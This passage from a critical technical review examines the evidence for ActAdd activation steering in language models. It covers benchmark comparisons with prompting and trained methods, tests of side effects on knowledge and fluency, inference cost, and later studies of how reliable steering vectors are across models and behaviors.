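The point about stronger methods is only partly right. Without the two rows for language model arithmetic, ActAdd would have the best score for shifting sentiment from negative to positive and would trail PREADD by only 0.002 on RealToxicityPrompts. But Dekoninck and colleagues published language model arithmetic in November 2023, seven months before version 4, so it was already available when Turner et al. made the claim. PREADD was in their tables from the start, and its disadvantage in fluency came from the mismatched measurements. The common settings therefore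 seem to matter at least as much as the new competitors.

The remaining argument for ActAdd is that it needs little compute, but so do some of its rivals. Turner et al. write that language model arithmetic requires several trained models. That is true of some versions, such as the one with a classifier, but many of Dekoninck and colleagues' examples use a single model under different prompts. PREADD needs no training either. These methods run the model more than once per token, while ActAdd computes its vector once and then adds it. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by up to 67% with speculative sampling, in which a faster model proposes several tokens and the slower one checks them together.

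### AxBench: steering against stronger prompts

ActAdd's win over prompting in the rerun depends on how good the prompts were. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set up a harder comparison on the instruction-tuned 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

The benchmark covers 500 concepts for each model and layer, with the Golden Gate Bridge as one example. The model answers ordinary user instructions while a method pushes it to bring in the concept. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

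$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{relevance}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 1 on the three parts gets 1.2 overall, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. This sensibly penalizes methods that force the concept in by ruining the text. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then tested the best one on five other instructions.

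Wu and colleagues did not test ActAdd itself. The closest method is DiffMean, which averages the activations over 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the result to the activations. These are the average scores, out of a possible 2:

| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a machine-written prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
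| LoRA | Trains a small change to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a steering vector | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering through activations is "still far behind simple prompting and finetuning baselines". Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while DiffMean barely changed. ActAdd would probably not do much better than DiffMean, since it builds its vector from only one pair of prompts, but it could behave differently because it adds the vector only at the front of the text.

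In a separate test of recognizing a concept in existing text, DiffMean had the highest average score of any method. Given a random text with the concept and a random text without it, DiffMean ranks them correctly about 94% of the time. Its low steering score therefore doesn't mean that it found the wrong direction, since a direction that is good for recognizing a concept can evidently be poor for producing it. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single vector, and it scores more than twice as high as DiffMean at steering. The difference is that Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1's vector partly on how well the steered model predicts text about the concept, which is the kind of optimization ActAdd was designed to avoid.

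Later work has revised part of the AxBench ranking, but not the part relevant to ActAdd. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate concepts, had scored only 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labeled those concepts better, which raised the score close to LoRA's but left it well below prompting's.

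## Side effects and tests on other models

Steering can reduce fluency, which the sentiment and toxicity benchmarks measured. It could also impair a model's general knowledge. Turner and colleagues checked for this by testing GPT-2-XL on general-knowledge questions with and without the wedding vector.

### The general-knowledge test

The questions come from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, and are sentences with the last word missing. For example, "A salad spinner is used to remove" should continue with "water". The set has 29,774 sentences. The researchers dropped those whose answer takes more than one token, but they don't say how many remained. Some of the questions are hard for GPT-2 because they give very little context.

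The score is P@K, the share of questions whose correct answer is among the model's K most probable next tokens. If the correct answer is "water" and it is the third most likely token, the question counts as a failure for P@1 and a success for P@3 and P@10. The team plotted P@K for the steered and unsteered models over a range of K values. They found that steering had a "negligible impact" and showed the results in a chart without printing the scores.

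With this many questions, a large average loss would probably have shown up. But an average can hide changes in both directions. If steering makes the model lose 3% of its correct answers and gain the same number on other questions, the curve doesn't change.

The intervention in this test was also mild. The coefficient was apparently 1, as in the other wedding tests, and "weddings" minus a space is so short that it should directly alter activations only at the first word of each question. In the salad-spinner example that word is "A", so the vector doesn't directly affect the words that matter. The same vector barely affected prediction of unrelated text (a perplexity ratio of 0.994), so little change on ConceptNet is to be expected.

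Other demonstrations used coefficients of 10 or 15, and Turner et al. report no knowledge test at those strengths. The Eiffel Tower vector would have been a good one to test, since it is meant to change a fact. With it, GPT-2-XL's output directed visitors who wanted to see the tower to "the Vatican". Questions about Paris, Rome and other landmarks could have shown whether the vector also disrupted many other facts.

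ConceptNet tests recall, not reasoning. In the first version, the team wrote that GPT-2 was not sophisticated enough to show any effect of ActAdd on reasoning tasks. That was a fair reason in 2023, but it doesn't apply to Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the ICLR revision. The team still had "not examined" reasoning in that revision.

The revision, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, is also inconsistent about side effects. Its abstract qualifies its claim about them with "sometimes", but the body repeats the "negligible" finding from ConceptNet, and the discussion suggests that steering can work "without damaging general performance". The abstract fits the evidence better, given how much ActAdd reduced fluency on the revision's own benchmarks.

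### How strong a push the model tolerates

The anger demonstration changes the model's activations much more than the knowledge test did, because its steering vector at *c* = 10 is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to. If the two point in unrelated directions, their sum lies within about 6 degrees of the steering vector. Direction matters most because each later layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it.

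It seems surprising that the model still writes English after this. Part of the reason may be that the vector is added only to the start of the prompt. In "I think you're", it changes the activations at "I" and "think", and by layer 20 attention has already passed information from those words to later ones.

GPT-2-XL may also tolerate large disturbances of any kind. To test this, Turner and colleagues drew random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled them to the length of the anger vector at each position, and added them at the same place. They ran dozens of prompts through the anger-steered, randomly steered and unsteered models. For each they measured how far the next-token probabilities had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

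$$D = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here *p* is the steered model's probability for token *t*, and *q* is the unsteered model's. If the unsteered model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and steering changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If steering changes it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37.

The anger vector changed the probabilities less than the random vector did, so Turner et al. infer that its effects are more targeted. This is weak evidence on its own, because a vector with no effect would change the probabilities even less. The list of tokens that the wedding vector made more likely is better evidence of targeting.

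The comparison also used *c* = 1, a tenth of the strength in the anger demonstration. The team had the impression that a random vector as long as the anger vector at *c* = 10 changed the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as before, but they report no measurements of this. They also tried a vector made by subtracting the activations for spaces from those for random typing ("fdsajl; fs"), which disrupted the text. The strength of this vector is unclear because they mention both a length comparable to the anger vector's at *c* = 1 and a coefficient of 1,000.

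The coefficient alone doesn't predict when a vector will fail. The "weddings constantly" pair garbled the text at *c* = 100, but another pair did so at *c* = 7, well inside the usual search range. Its positive prompt was "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAHHHH", and its negative prompt was "I can say goose". The team added the vector at layer 10 to a passage about geese in New York's parks. GPT-2-XL produced fragments such as "I'm going to get my hands up in a moment" instead of following the rule. A fixed addition at the front of the text may be a poor way to convey a rule that applies only after a certain word.

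### Running cost

The first version of the paper includes a test of how much ActAdd slows a model down. The researchers timed GPT and OPT models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters on batches of 32 random sequences, each 64 tokens long. They ran 100 forward passes for each model and each of 10 random seeds, and then repeated this with a vector made from "This is a test prompt." and an empty prompt, added at layer 6. The measure was the extra time as a share of the original:

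$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{mean time with ActAdd}}{\text{mean time without}} - 1$$

If a forward pass takes 1.05 seconds with ActAdd and 1.00 without it, ActAdd adds 5% to inference time. This percentage stayed roughly flat as OPT models got larger, but fell as GPT models got larger.

This is plausible, since the two steering prompts add only about 14 tokens to the 2,048 in the batch. Most of the extra time is probably fixed overhead, which matters less in a large model. Computing the vector once and reusing it would reduce the slowdown further. The largest model tested is small by later standards, but nothing in the method suggests that the slowdown would grow with size. The June 2024 version still included the test, but version 5 omits it.

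### GPT-J and the first Llama

Turner et al. repeated the main wedding experiments on GPT-J-6B, which has four times as many parameters as GPT-2-XL. Their charts show the change in token probabilities, the KL divergence, and the perplexity ratio at layers 6 and 16 for a range of coefficients. They again report an effect concentrated on wedding-related tokens. This replicates the topic result on a second model but does not cover the ConceptNet test.

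The evidence for Llama-1-13B consists of printed examples. The team reused five contrast pairs from the GPT-2-XL demonstrations, and two of them worked:

| Vector | User's prompt | Steered continuation | Worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | I want to kill you because you're such a | "beautiful woman, and you've got the most amazing eyes" | Yes |
| Love | I hate you because | "you are the best person in my life" | Yes |
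| Anger | I think you're | "a very lucky person" | No |
| Eiffel Tower in Rome | To see the eiffel tower, people flock to | "paris from all over the world" | No |
| Never talking about harm | A rock hurtles toward a child, and sadly it (shortened) | "hit him right on his head" | No |

Even the love example is less impressive than it looks, because the unsteered model had already continued with "I love you because your lies make me feel alive".

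The failures may be due to the choice of layers and coefficients rather than the vectors. The researchers kept the settings they had found for GPT-2-XL, but Llama-1-13B has 40 layers instead of 48 and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers instead of 1,600. Layer 24 is halfway through GPT-2-XL but 60% of the way through Llama-1-13B. A new grid search might have fixed some of the three failures, but the paper doesn't report one.

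The two successes out of five on Llama-1-13B don't give a success rate, because the team chose these pairs for working on GPT-2-XL and printed the best of three completions for each. The benchmark scores for OPT and Llama 3 are better evidence of transfer, since they average over a thousand or more prompts and include the failures. But they cover only the love vector, one of the two that also worked on Llama-1-13B. For anger, changed facts and the avoidance of harm, the only evidence outside GPT-2-XL is one failed example each.

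### Damage in later tests

Hao and three co-authors tested side effects more broadly, on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Most of their vectors came from contrastive activation addition (CAA), a successor to ActAdd that averages the activation difference over many pairs of examples. They also made some vectors from just one pair of descriptions each, such as "Strategize to maximize control over decision-making processes" and "Actively defer authority to humans to avoid centralized influence". They call these vectors ActAdd, but they used only the activations at the last token of each description, whereas Turner et al. subtract the activations of whole prompts position by position.

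The CAA vectors were built from multiple-choice questions. On similar questions, they shifted answers in the intended direction up to a strength of about 2 on the smaller model and 6 on the larger one. Stronger steering had the opposite effect as the text broke down. The single-pair vectors generalized poorly to these questions, although they did somewhat better on the larger model.

The team then wrote 540 unfamiliar questions with the help of another model and had Llama 3 70B rate the answers for the target behavior and for coherence. Neither kind of vector clearly changed behavior, and single-pair vectors reduced coherence faster than averaged ones as the strength increased, presumably because averaging cancels features that happen to differ between two particular prompts. The researchers did not check Llama's ratings against human ratings.

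They also found that steering at a strength of 1 worsened perplexity on almost every topic. They measured how well the steered model predicted the unsteered model's own answers. Some worsening is almost inevitable on this test, because a vector that successfully changes an answer makes the original answer less likely. The rise in perplexity on topics unrelated to the vector is more troubling, because the vector wasn't meant to change those answers.

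Hao concludes that larger models resist damage better, based on the coherence ratings. The same team's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, point the other way. These are the changes in score at a strength of 2, relative to the unsteered model:

| Pairs averaged into the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
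| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The larger model did worse at all ten sample sizes the team tried. This makes the general claim hard to accept, but it doesn't prove that larger models are more fragile, because a strength of 2 may not perturb both models equally.

ActAdd's large losses with a single pair may not carry over to pairs like "Love" and "Hate". Each pair in this test is the same question followed by "(A)" in one prompt and "(B)" in the other. A vector from one such pair probably pushes the model toward a letter as much as toward a behavior, which would greatly lower its score on a multiple-choice test. Averaging over questions where the letter matching the behavior varies would remove that push, and the losses do shrink quickly with more pairs.

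A stricter test for damage sets a limit on it in advance. In *How Far Can You Steer*, Raj (2026) did this for CAA on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal. For each behavior and direction, Raj chose the coefficient between −2 and 2 that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three capability tests under 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tried the same settings, unchanged, on new questions.

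The effects on behavior mostly persisted on the new questions, but only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit both changed behavior and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Sampling noise probably explains part of the failure at 1 point. A setting passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval stayed within the limit, and each test had only 1,172 to 1,500 questions. If steering flipped 5% of the answers at random, with no average loss, that lower end would be about a point below zero.

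Raj's controls are also stronger than the early random-vector test. The CAA vectors changed the target behavior substantially more than random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated output equally. This supports the idea that a vector's direction matters, not just its length. However, some settings that passed all three capability tests still harmed other abilities, which Raj checked with math problems and encyclopedia text. A clean result on ConceptNet alone is therefore weak evidence that other abilities are unharmed.

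### Variation across models and behaviors

Like ActAdd on Llama-1-13B, other steering methods have had mixed results. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, not including ActAdd, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DoLa compares the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. Function vectors add up the average outputs of selected attention heads, and task vectors replace the activations at one layer with those from a prompt that contains worked examples.

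DoLa raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32%, but it did not improve the scores of Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, and it lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. The original DoLa results came only from the first Llama family.

Function vectors are closer to ActAdd, since they too add a vector to the residual stream. Da Silva and colleagues used them and task vectors for 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They asked how often a vector could replace five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model-and-task combinations that reached each fraction of the five-example score:

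| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The researchers chose the best settings from 64 combinations of strength and number of attention heads at every layer, scored on only 50 test words per task. Picking the maximum from so many tries inflates the method's scores, yet in about a quarter of cases it still reached less than half the five-example score. The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' architecture but found no clear pattern. These results don't estimate ActAdd's failure rate, but they are a good reason not to assume that a vector that works on two or three models will work on the next.

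Even within one model, some behaviors are much easier to steer than others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause by applying CAA to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. One good predictor was how well the individual pairs agreed on a direction. For a pair with activation difference *d* and an averaged steering vector *v*, the agreement is the cosine similarity:

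$$\cos(d, v) = \frac{d \cdot v}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a similarity of 0.89 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so it describes neither pair well. Steering was more reliable for behaviors whose differences were similar to their average.

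Steering was also more reliable where the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when no single straight direction captures how the model represents a behavior. Rewording the training prompts didn't solve this problem. Seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors.

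An ActAdd user can't run the agreement check on a single contrast pair, because the average of one difference is that same difference, so the two always agree perfectly. Adding a few pairs, such as "Adore" and "Despise" beside "Love" and "Hate", would make the check possible with very little extra work. Nobody has yet shown that the check predicts successful steering for prompts this short.
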